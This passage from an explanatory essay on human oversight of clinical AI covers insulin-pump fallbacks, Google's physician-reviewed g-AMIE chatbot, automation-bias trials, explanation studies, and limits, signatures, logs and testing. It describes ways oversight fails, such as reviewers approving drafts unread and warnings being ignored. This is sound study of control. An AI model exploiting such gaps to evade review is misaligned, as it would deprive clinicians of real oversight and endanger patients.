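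The programmed basal rates make no difference in normal automatic use, but they take effect in Manual Mode. Suppose a woman's adaptive rate has settled at 0.6 units an hour, but her basal programme is still at 1.2 from two years ago. If the sensor drops out, the fallback gives her 0.6. If she sees that the sensor is wrong and switches to Manual Mode, as the guide instructs, her background insulin doubles to 1.2. A clinic can prevent this by checking the basal programme at every visit.

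A patient who uses automated insulin delivery may also be out of practice at dosing without it. In the study of Omnipod 5 users, the median person spent 99 per cent of the time in automated mode, leaving only about a quarter of an hour a day to practise. The study did not test whether people had lost the skill. Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology* tells users always to be ready to inject insulin some other way, and the iLet displays daily totals that could help someone work out those injections. Patients could also rehearse a day without automation while a clinician is available to answer questions.

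A handover works only if the person knows it is happening. Omnipod 5 switches to its fallback after 20 minutes without readings, but the alarm for missing readings sounds only after an hour. In the 40 minutes between, the only sign is the word "Limited" on the home screen. There is a case for a later alarm, since many signal losses are brief and people would learn to ignore frequent alarms.

A different alarm sounds when the Pod has withheld insulin, or given the maximum, for too long. The likely causes include a faulty sensor and a leaking Pod, neither of which the algorithm can fix. Older Pods made the user switch to Manual Mode for at least five minutes to show that someone was dealing with the problem. Newer ones ask the user to check their blood glucose with a meter and tap "OK". This is less of a nuisance, but users can tap "OK" without checking, especially when half asleep.

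### A chatbot that may ask but not advise

Google's researchers limited their medical chatbot by subject because a numerical limit, like the maximum on an insulin dose, can't separate safe sentences from dangerous ones. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the chatbot, g-AMIE, which takes a patient's history by text but may not offer a diagnosis or suggest tests, treatment or lifestyle changes for that patient. A physician reviews the case later and decides what to tell the patient.

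The system has several parts, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. One conducts the conversation by collecting the patient's history, forming a list of possible diagnoses, asking questions to tell them apart, and then summarising the history so that the patient can correct it. A second checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice, up to three times. A third turns the conversation into a medical note and drafts a message to the patient.

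The second part is a check rather than a hard limit, because it is a language model that classifies what counts as advice. People find this difficult too. Three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations and agreed on 80 per cent of them. g-AMIE's reply to one patient, that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, was borderline.

Vedadi and colleagues designed the review screen with 10 outpatient physicians, who had 6 to 30 years' experience. In one-hour interviews, the physicians explained how they make decisions and sketched the screen they would want. They asked to see the original conversation and edit the note, and they preferred a familiar format that separates the patient's report, measurements, the assessment and the plan. The finished screen shows the conversation on the left, the note in the middle and a draft message on the right. The physician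 can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

### Sixty simulated patients

The test used actors and 60 invented cases. Half the cases involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician assistants to handle alone. Each actor played the same case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The clinicians had to follow g-AMIE's rule against giving advice. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and 19 more rated the results.

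| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Right diagnosis listed first, as marked by an AI program | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message accepted by the reviewing physician, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The comparison favours g-AMIE because the clinicians had no training in this way of working. Physicians in particular learn to connect the history with the diagnosis as they talk. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company or its subsidiaries, warn against using the figures to judge how clinicians perform in practice. The actors playing patients were also not ill, and nobody could examine them.

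More surprisingly, the physicians' edits in the review step improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Their edits improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. The difference is probably partly because an edit is more likely to spoil a good list of diagnoses than a bad one. The raters and reviewers may also have disagreed about what a good note looks like. Still, the raters thought the reviewing physician had failed to edit g-AMIE's message appropriately in 26 of the 60 cases.

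The reviewers caught invented or misremembered details, which appeared about as often in the clinicians' notes as in g-AMIE's. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and counted the lack of such pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A reviewer could find this error by comparing the note with the conversation, which is a good reason to keep the conversation on the screen.

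Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 per cent less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text. The consultation times come from an earlier study, so the difference is a rough estimate. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were wordier. In interviews, reviewers said the work was demanding and that they wanted more options than sending the message or arranging a follow-up, such as asking the patient a question directly.

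### Editing what the AI has drafted

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, looked more closely at how doctors change a draft. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing drafts from GPT-4o directly, or telling the AI in words what to change. Other doctors in the group then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

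| Method | Average time per answer | Average time when the doctor made changes | Drafts changed | Answers rated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52 seconds | Not applicable | Not applicable | 14 of 144 |
| Editing directly | 28 seconds | 50 seconds | 34 of 144 | 7 of 144 |
| Instructing the AI | 46 seconds | 85 seconds | 51 of 144 | 5 of 144 |

Doctors who edited a draft took about as long as those who wrote their own answer. The time saved came from the 110 drafts that doctors accepted unchanged, after an average of about 21 seconds each. That is long enough to read a short paragraph, so it doesn't prove carelessness, but some doctors admitted leaving in advice they disagreed with. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but kept the AI's "one week" because it was "not completely wrong".

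The drafts also contained plain errors, including a statement in one that the surgery does not involve a needle in the eye. A doctor who was editing the draft changed it to say that needles are used. Another, who was instructing the AI, had it delete the sentence, which removed the error but left the answer with no mention of the needle.

Instructions, like misleading settings, can have effects the doctor didn't intend. In five instances the AI did something other than what the doctor asked, such as deleting the second sentence instead of the third. The doctors noticed because the screen highlighted every change, and they could go back to an earlier version. Without the highlighting, they would have had to reread the whole answer after each instruction. Three doctors who worked on their phones still preferred giving instructions to editing by hand, because selecting and deleting text on a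 small screen was tedious.

AI-assisted answers scored higher than the doctors' own for accuracy, completeness and safety. They were also almost four times as long, which may explain much of the difference in completeness. No patients rated the answers, and the doctors thought patients would prefer shorter ones.

### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) proposed a five-level scale that classifies a particular task and action in its workflow, not a whole product. This suits both cases here because each combines several levels.

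| Level | What the system may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Give information | The pump's glucose graph |
| A1 | Advise | The diagnoses that g-AMIE proposes in its note |
| A2 | Prepare an action and carry it out once a person approves | g-AMIE's message to the patient; a meal bolus on Omnipod 5 |
| A3 | Act within agreed bounds without approval of each case | Omnipod 5's doses every five minutes; g-AMIE's questions to the patient |
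| A4 | Manage care and adapt on its own | Neither clearly, though the pump's adaptive rate comes close |

The last row is debatable. Omnipod 5 changes its own baseline with each new Pod, but it can't set its own target or begin a different kind of treatment, so A3 seems the better fit. A small difference in design can also change a task's level. Meal dosing is A2 on Omnipod 5, where the user approves a stated dose, but A3 on the iLet, where the user announces a meal and the pump sets the dose.

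The boundary between A2 and A3 matters most for control because, from A3 up, a person no longer approves each action before it happens. Instead, a person has approved a kind of action in advance, so any mistake reaches the patient before anyone can object.

### When nobody can approve every step

Omnipod 5 makes 288 dosing decisions a day, many while the wearer is asleep. Nobody could approve them all, and waiting for approval would be dangerous when glucose is falling. For written answers, the problem is volume. A doctor who spends 28 seconds on each draft would need nearly eight hours to check 1,000. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot on the telehealth platform Alan. A general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, so the service can't handle more conversations than its doctors have time to follow. g-AMIE's physicians review the finished case without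 that deadline, but someone still has to read every case.

One alternative is to approve a system's rules instead of its individual actions. Liu and Liu suggest a written "automation scope of practice" that records what a system may do and under what conditions. The system would lose some of its authority when those conditions no longer hold. Similarly, Omnipod 5 already stops adjusting doses after 20 minutes without sensor readings. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), legislation that Utah officials drafted in November 2026 includes a category for systems that carry out a clinical action under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews it.

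Another control is to require a clinician's approval for only some cases. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose letting an AI act alone on cases that meet set criteria and having it support a clinician on the rest. Sharma and colleagues suggest that nurse educators or patient counsellors could check routine answers and pass risky or unclear ones to a doctor. Either way, someone has to decide which cases are routine, and a dangerous case labelled routine may never reach a doctor. A hospital could have doctors check a random sample of the routine cases to estimate how often this happens.

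How much a system may do alone should also depend on what happens when it is wrong. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), which concerns systems that act physically on patients, asks whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or treat its effects, and limit the damage. An insulin pump does fairly well on these questions. The sensor usually shows falling glucose, the wearer can stop the pump and eat sugar, and the ceiling limits each dose. But a sensor that reads too high both causes an overdose and hides it, so the wearer still needs a separate meter and should trust symptoms over the screen.

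The same questions can help a hospital decide which messages need a doctor's approval. If an answer about swimming after cataract surgery is too cautious, a nurse can correct it the next day with little harm done. If a message wrongly reassures someone with chest pain, the mistake may go unnoticed until the patient collapses, so a physician should continue to approve each reply about symptoms like chest pain.

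## Whether clinicians use the controls well

A physician who must approve every reply about chest pain protects patients only if she notices the wrong replies. Sliders, corrections and explanations also help only if people use them well. Researchers have judged these controls by four measures, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on all four.

Liking is whether people find a system pleasant or would choose to use it. Trust is how much they believe in it. Appropriate reliance is how often they follow good advice and reject bad advice. Patient outcome is what happens to the patient afterwards. A questionnaire can measure liking and trust, but measuring appropriate reliance requires cases where someone knows whether the advice was right.

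Suppose a program advises radiologists whether a scan shows cancer. Its maker adds a slider that lets them adjust the displayed risk slightly, but never enough to change the advice. The radiologists read 100 scans without the slider and 100 similar scans with it, and the advice is right for 80 scans in each set.

| Measure | Without the slider | With the slider |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.6 |
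| Right advice followed | 68 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Appropriate reliance | 83 of 100 | 77 of 100 |

Trust rises, and the radiologists follow the advice 87 times instead of 73, but they follow ten more wrong recommendations and only four more right ones. Because there are only two possible answers, appropriate reliance equals the number of correct diagnoses. The radiologists make 77 correct diagnoses, fewer than if they had followed the program every time. Patients might still benefit if the four extra correct diagnoses were cancers and the ten extra mistakes led only to repeat scans.

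Studies often show only that clinicians trust a system more. Pathologists trusted SMILY's adjustable search more than a plain list, but had no detectable gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. Neither increase in trust shows that users rejected more of the software's mistakes.

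People's ratings of how much the AI influenced them also don't show whether they used it well. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that AI improved accuracy for 65 of 185 medical students and reduced it for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. The paper concludes that students did not appear to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence, but a student whom the AI had misled was correct to call it influential. To find out whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have had to ask them whether the AI had made their answers better or worse.

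### Trained physicians and planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, found that training did not fully protect physicians from this bias. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically.

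The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual reference sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice, giving credit for the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

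The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the "flawed" group's cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, physicians resisted the bad advice and put the right diagnosis first in about 62 per cent of the cases with errors.

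The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap was harm from bad advice. Suppose physicians would get 75 per cent of these cases right on their own, 90 per cent with good advice and 62 per cent with bad advice. Of the 28-point gap, 15 points would then be the benefit of good advice and 13 the harm from bad advice. The gap does show that physicians relied on the advice, since physicians who ignored it would have scored about the same in both groups.

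### A warning beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning could reduce this bias. In the study, 72 physicians trained in AI received six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time everyone's recommendations contained serious errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first cue was the model's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, calculated by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

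The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the combination helped, although the true gain could be small. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything. The case-specific cue is the more plausible cause, because only it indicated which recommendations to doubt, but this is a guess.

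A hospital could add such a warning to a closed system, because the other models need only the case and the recommendation. The warning would be least useful when all the models make the same mistake. Errors that researchers plant in one model's answer are probably easier for other models to catch than errors caused by a gap in the medical literature they all trained on.

Wrong advice was also far more common in the trial than it should be in a hospital. Suppose the traffic light turns red for 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89 per cent of red lights mark wrong advice. If only 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, that share falls to 30 per cent, and physicians may start to ignore the light. A hospital would have to choose the threshold for red as carefully as it would for any other alert.

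### Explanations of skin lesions

Explanations are supposed to let users judge advice for themselves, rather than rely on warnings about when to doubt it. As more patients use AI tools, it matters whether explanations work for people without medical training. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports separate experiments with the public and with primary care physicians.

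In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each classified 12 skin images as showing a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten images and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction alone or with a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
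| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. They still produced the largest overall gain in accuracy, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58 per cent. Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether an explanation helps people judge advice, because when the AI is accurate enough, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will raise overall accuracy.

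In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task: naming the skin disease in each image, with no patient history and dozens of possible conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Physicians gained 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 points when it came with a written explanation, though this difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy.

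Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures support it only weakly. Physicians who were right 11.5 per cent of the time had little accuracy to lose, and a physician who followed bad advice by replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would get the same score.

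The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It counts people as deferential if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. A physician with an 11.5 per cent chance of being right would get two such images wrong 78 per cent of the time without looking at the AI. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of them counted as deferential. This comparison removes the difference in tasks, but the students' lower skill could produce the same pattern.

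Written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better. The correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows which of her diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a dermatologist, even if her own accuracy hasn't improved.

Whether clinicians see the AI's answer before or after giving their own may also matter. Half of the participants in each experiment answered first, and the others saw the AI's answer first. Among physicians with written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share who were deferential by 19 points. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a suggestion that software make users commit to a diagnosis before it shows its own. Yet final accuracy in the experiments was about the same in either order. A department could reasonably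 try a setting that hides the AI's answer until the clinician has given one, but it should measure whether the extra step catches more mistakes.

### Negotiating with a treatment recommendation

Doctors can accept part of a treatment plan, which they usually can't do with a diagnosis. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues watched 24 intensive-care clinicians do this with a system for treating sepsis. The model sorted patients into 750 states. For each state, it estimated which of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) would give the best chance of survival over time.

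Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from past records. They had no AI for one patient. For the other three, they saw, in order, a recommendation in words, one with a chart of the most influential measurements, and one with a chart of alternative treatments. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
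|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being swayed |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took up parts of the advice and changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed a recommendation completely or dismissed it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

One negotiator agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Another was happy to let the AI suggest the exact amount of fluid once they agreed on the general plan. Others rejected its doses as absurdly small, and one compared 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

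Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart of influential measurements than when they saw words alone. But they chose the same overall treatment as the AI about 42 per cent of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33 per cent when they saw no recommendation. From the ratings alone, the researchers would have concluded that the explanations changed how clinicians used the system. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity may also have affected the ratings.

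The best treatment for these patients is unknown, so the study can describe how clinicians relied on the advice but not whether they should have followed it more often. Negotiation also carries a risk, because a doctor who accepts the recommended vasopressor but doubles the fluid has chosen a combination that the model may have rated poorly. A control interface could let the doctor enter the combination she prefers and show the model's estimate for it. She could then see the disagreement, though the estimate might be wrong.

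Eleven clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see whether the circulation responds to extra fluid. They treated a disagreement with the AI as a reason to examine the patient, and adjusting a slider cannot replace that examination.

### An assistant for kidney and pregnancy care

More recent evidence comes from a study of AICare, a system that estimates the risk of serious events in kidney disease and of preterm birth. It shows how a patient's risk has changed over time, lists the factors behind the estimate and gives a written recommendation. Users can open each factor to see the underlying measurements. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians, who assessed cases with and without it.

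Clinicians reported less mental effort (p = .023) and more confidence in their decisions (p = .018) with AICare. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight of them, all at one hospital. These eight were right 72.5 per cent of the time with AICare and 62.5 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .619). Judging by the reported figures, seven of the ten test patients were low-risk, so calling every patient low-risk would have been right 70 per cent of the time.

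It is unclear whether the rise in confidence was justified, because a group of eight clinicians is too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy. Accuracy rose from 56 to 80 per cent among the five senior clinicians and fell from 73 to 60 per cent among the three juniors. Experience may therefore matter, but the group is too small to show whether it does.

In screen recordings of 12 clinicians, seniors inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors, and switched more often between past trends and current values. Zhu and colleagues describe this as experts challenging the AI's logic while juniors used it to structure their thinking. However, only three of the 12 clinicians were juniors, and a clinician can check a value without noticing that it is wrong.

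### Why a small adjustment is enough to win people over

Psychologists have studied how control changes people's willingness to use an algorithm, though mostly outside medicine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well high-school students had done on a mathematics test. Participants earned more for better predictions and could use either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

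In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32 per cent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, and 76 per cent chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted change.

| Permitted change to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
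| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

People who could adjust the model also made better predictions, because more of them used the model, which predicted better than they did. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5. The control therefore made people accept the model but gave them little power to correct it.

Accepting a model more readily helps when the model is more accurate than its user. A clinician who is right more often than the software would do worse by accepting it more readily, unless she also rejected its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues replicated their own main results in further experiments, including one with a different forecasting task, but these did not test doctors or decisions about patients.

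*The illusion of control* (2018) reports that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Users often blamed themselves when the feed did not behave as they expected. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports a partial replication with 762 US adults, some of whom had a slider that supposedly filtered posts by popularity but actually shuffled them. The estimated gain in satisfaction from having a slider was only about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 1 point in the original study. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users also found a small effect.

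The broader idea that choice creates an illusion of control has also weakened. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get a good result unless it actually improved their chances. Designers of medical software therefore have little reason to assume that any slider will give users a false sense of control. But a misleading label can still cause users to misunderstand a setting. For example, the maximum basal rate on Omnipod 5 sounds like a limit on automatic insulin doses, but it doesn't limit them.

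### False confidence or a way to find errors

Critics can use these results to argue that controls create false confidence, because a doctor who has adjusted a result may feel that it is partly her own and stop looking for mistakes. The forecasting experiments partly support this argument, since a trivial adjustment made people much more willing to use a model. They do not show that people then overlooked errors they would otherwise have caught.

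Defenders of the controls can reply that they help clinicians find errors. The pathologists who cropped out a suspicious part of an image and searched again were testing the software. A radiologist who corrects a finding and sees the diagnosis stay the same learns that the diagnosis may not depend on that finding, which she could not test with a fixed result. These examples show what users can do, but the studies did not count how many more mistakes users caught with the controls.

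Which side is right probably depends on the type of control. A control that lets clinicians change an input and see the consequences gives them new evidence about the system, whereas one that only lets them adjust the final number slightly gives them a say in the result but no new reason to believe it. Makers should be especially careful with controls that only adjust the final number, because these can raise acceptance even when they can't correct a serious error.

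A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to work with or without a lever, give them both right and wrong advice, and count how often they follow each. It would have to be larger than most of these studies. Researchers would need about 350 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the rejection of wrong advice from 60 to 70 per cent. If each clinician saw five wrong recommendations, each group would need at least 70 clinicians. Qazi and colleagues came closest, with 72 physicians in total, but they tested a warning, not a lever.

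### Time pressure and loss of skill

Checking a system takes time. In the AICare study, senior clinicians spent an average of 132 seconds on a case with the software and 114 seconds without it, which would add about 12 minutes to a day with 40 patients. The three juniors were faster with the software, averaging 75 seconds instead of 111. Both differences could be due to chance, but they fit the recordings, in which seniors checked more than juniors.

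*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the warning-cue trial's registration on Veeva, lists fatigue during long shifts and financial pressure to work fast as reasons physicians may accept AI advice uncritically. These are reasonable concerns, but the trial did not vary either. In the earlier trial, physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still followed some of the planted errors. It is an open question whether they would follow more with two minutes per case, and a hospital that plans to use AI to shorten appointments should want the answer first.

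Loss of skill is harder to study because it may take months to appear. Zhu and colleagues mention it as a risk for junior clinicians, but their experiment, like the others here, did not follow people over time. Skill loss would weaken every control that relies on clinical judgement, because a doctor who can no longer read a scan unaided has little basis for rejecting bad advice about it. A department could test for it by having clinicians assess a few cases without AI before introducing the system, then comparable cases, also without AI, at regular intervals afterwards. These cases would also keep them in practice.

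## What can be guaranteed from outside, and what the law asks

Clinicians overlook some of a system's mistakes, so a hospital needs to know which protections still work when nobody has noticed a problem. That depends on how each protection is enforced. Software that blocks doses above a set limit works whether or not anyone is paying attention, but a reviewer's signature protects patients only to the extent that the reviewer checked carefully.

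### Five ways to back a promise

The table starts with the firmest kind of guarantee and ends with the weakest.

| What backs the promise | Example of an exact promise | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software around the model | No single dose exceeds 0.2 units | Every dose goes through the check, and the check has no bugs | Many permitted doses add up to an overdose |
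| The model's structure | The score never falls when one input rises and the others stay the same | The maker built the model this way | The patient's real risk falls as the input rises |
| Statistics | The alert misses at most 5 per cent of cases on average | New patients resemble the earlier ones | The hospital starts to admit a different group of patients |
| Testing | The failure rate is below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence | The test cases are independent and typical | The maker releases a new version |
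| The maker's word | Whatever the maker states | The maker is honest and has checked | The hospital learns of the mistake after a patient has come to harm |

The most reliable guarantees are also the narrowest. A dose cap, for example, limits how much of a drug a patient gets but can't ensure that the patient needed it. A maker can promise that its product is "safe", which is what patients care about, but a hospital can't enforce that promise.

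Conformal methods for setting alert thresholds are the main example of a statistical guarantee. A hospital has to rely on the maker's statements for facts that only the maker can see, such as whether the training data included patients later used for testing. The hospital can strengthen such a statement by writing it into the contract, with a penalty if it is false.

### Limits, signatures and logs

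A hard limit is often a few lines of code between the model and the pump, but there are several ways to get it wrong. For example, a cap of 0.2 units every five minutes still allows 2.4 units an hour, or 19.2 units during eight hours of sleep, so a pump also needs a limit on the total over several hours.

The check also has to handle invalid values. When a calculation breaks down, a program may return a special value called "not a number". In standard computer arithmetic, "not a number" is never greater than anything, so a check that reads "if the dose is greater than the cap, deliver the cap" would let it through to the pump. It is safer to deliver a dose only if it lies between zero and the cap, and to switch to the fallback in every other case.

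A required signature guarantees that no message goes out until someone with the right account approves it, but not that this person read the message carefully or agreed with it. The eye surgeons who edited AI drafts approved some advice they would not themselves have given.

A log provides a record of what happened but does not prevent anything. It is useful as evidence only if users can't alter it and it shows which settings were active for each patient. A list of changes is not enough if nobody can tell from it whether a threshold set on Friday night was still in force on Monday.

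A hospital can't confirm from outside that a maker's limit is separate code rather than something the model has learned, but it can sometimes add a limit of its own. If the AI's recommendations pass through the hospital's prescribing system, that system can block any dose above a maximum, whether a clinician or the AI proposed it. This doesn't work for a device like an automated insulin pump, which delivers the drug itself.

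### A score that can only rise

A model is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score. In symbols, if patients x and x′ differ only in input j, and xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Makers can build a model so that raising a given input never lowers the score. In a weighted sum, they only have to keep that input's weight from going below zero. In a decision tree, the training program rejects any split that would give a lower score to patients with the higher value. The guarantee then holds for every possible patient, including those nobody has tested.

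"With everything else unchanged" is a stricter condition than it sounds. Suppose a model scores the risk of a side effect as

score = weight in kg / 100 + dose in mg per kg

The score is guaranteed to rise with each input when the other stays the same, but it can fall when raising one input also lowers the other. For example, a doctor corrects the recorded weight of a patient taking 100 mg from 50 kg to 100 kg. The score falls from 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 to 1 + 1 = 2, because the higher weight also halves the dose per kilogram.

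The rule may also be medically wrong. Sepsis can cause a fever or an abnormally low temperature. A model whose score can only rise with temperature would consistently underestimate the risk in patients with low temperatures.

A hospital can disprove a claim of this kind with a single counterexample, but it can't prove the claim by testing, because there are always more combinations of inputs to try. Until someone inspects the model, the hospital has to rely on its own test results and the manufacturer's assurances.

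### Testing a lever on stored cases

A hospital with outside access can still learn a lot about a lever before anyone uses it on patients. It needs a test copy of the product, a set of past cases and someone to compare the outputs:

1. Write down the version and the value of every setting.
2. Run each case twice without changing anything. If the results differ, the system has some randomness, and each later step needs several runs per case.
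3. Sweep the lever over its range, running every case at the lowest value, the default, the highest value and several in between.
4. Check case by case that the result moved in the right direction.
5. Check that no other output moved.
6. Put the lever back to its default and confirm that the original results return.

The fourth step must be done on individual cases because totals can hide mistakes. Suppose a sepsis alert has a threshold of 25 and mutes further alerts for eight hours after the first. One patient's score reaches 16 at 2 a.m. and 26 at 8 a.m., so the alert sounds at 8. If the department lowers the threshold to 15, the alert sounds at 2 and is then muted until 10. The lower threshold has removed the alert at 8, when the patient was sicker. Total alerts may well have gone up, and a manager who checked only the total would not notice the problem.

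The fifth step catches side effects. For example, chest X-ray software might display at most three marks per image. If a radiologist lowers the threshold for collapsed lung, the extra marks could push out marks for fluid on, say, seven of 300 images. The slider does what its label suggests, but it also changes a finding the label doesn't mention, and checking only the marks for collapsed lung would miss that change.

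Hospitals should deliberately include some difficult cases, such as images with implants or records with missing values, because these help find faults. To estimate how common faults are, a hospital also needs a random sample of its usual patients, and it should keep the two sets separate.

### What 300 clean cases show

Suppose the lever behaves correctly in all 300 randomly chosen cases. If its failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With p at 1 per cent, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A lever that fails 1 per cent of the time or more would therefore pass this test less than one time in 20. This is what it means to have 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. The 95 per cent upper limit after n cases without a failure is about 3/n.

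| Cases | Failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A one per cent limit may still allow many failures, since a department that reads 40,000 scans a year could have up to 400. A hospital that tests six levers and wants 95 per cent confidence in all six results together needs about 480 cases without a failure, rather than 300, though it can use the same cases for every lever.

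The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 scans come from 60 patients with five scans each, a fault triggered by one patient's anatomy tends to appear in all five of that patient's scans or in none. With a correlation of 0.5 between scans of the same patient, the 300 scans carry about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3 per cent.

The test shows very little about rare groups of patients. If 1 per cent of patients have had a lung removed, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. Three results without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent in that group. A lever that failed for every member of a group making up 0.5 per cent of patients would pass the test 22 per cent of the time. Deliberately collecting cases from the rare group solves this, but a small hospital may have to pool its records with others to find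 enough.

### When the version changes

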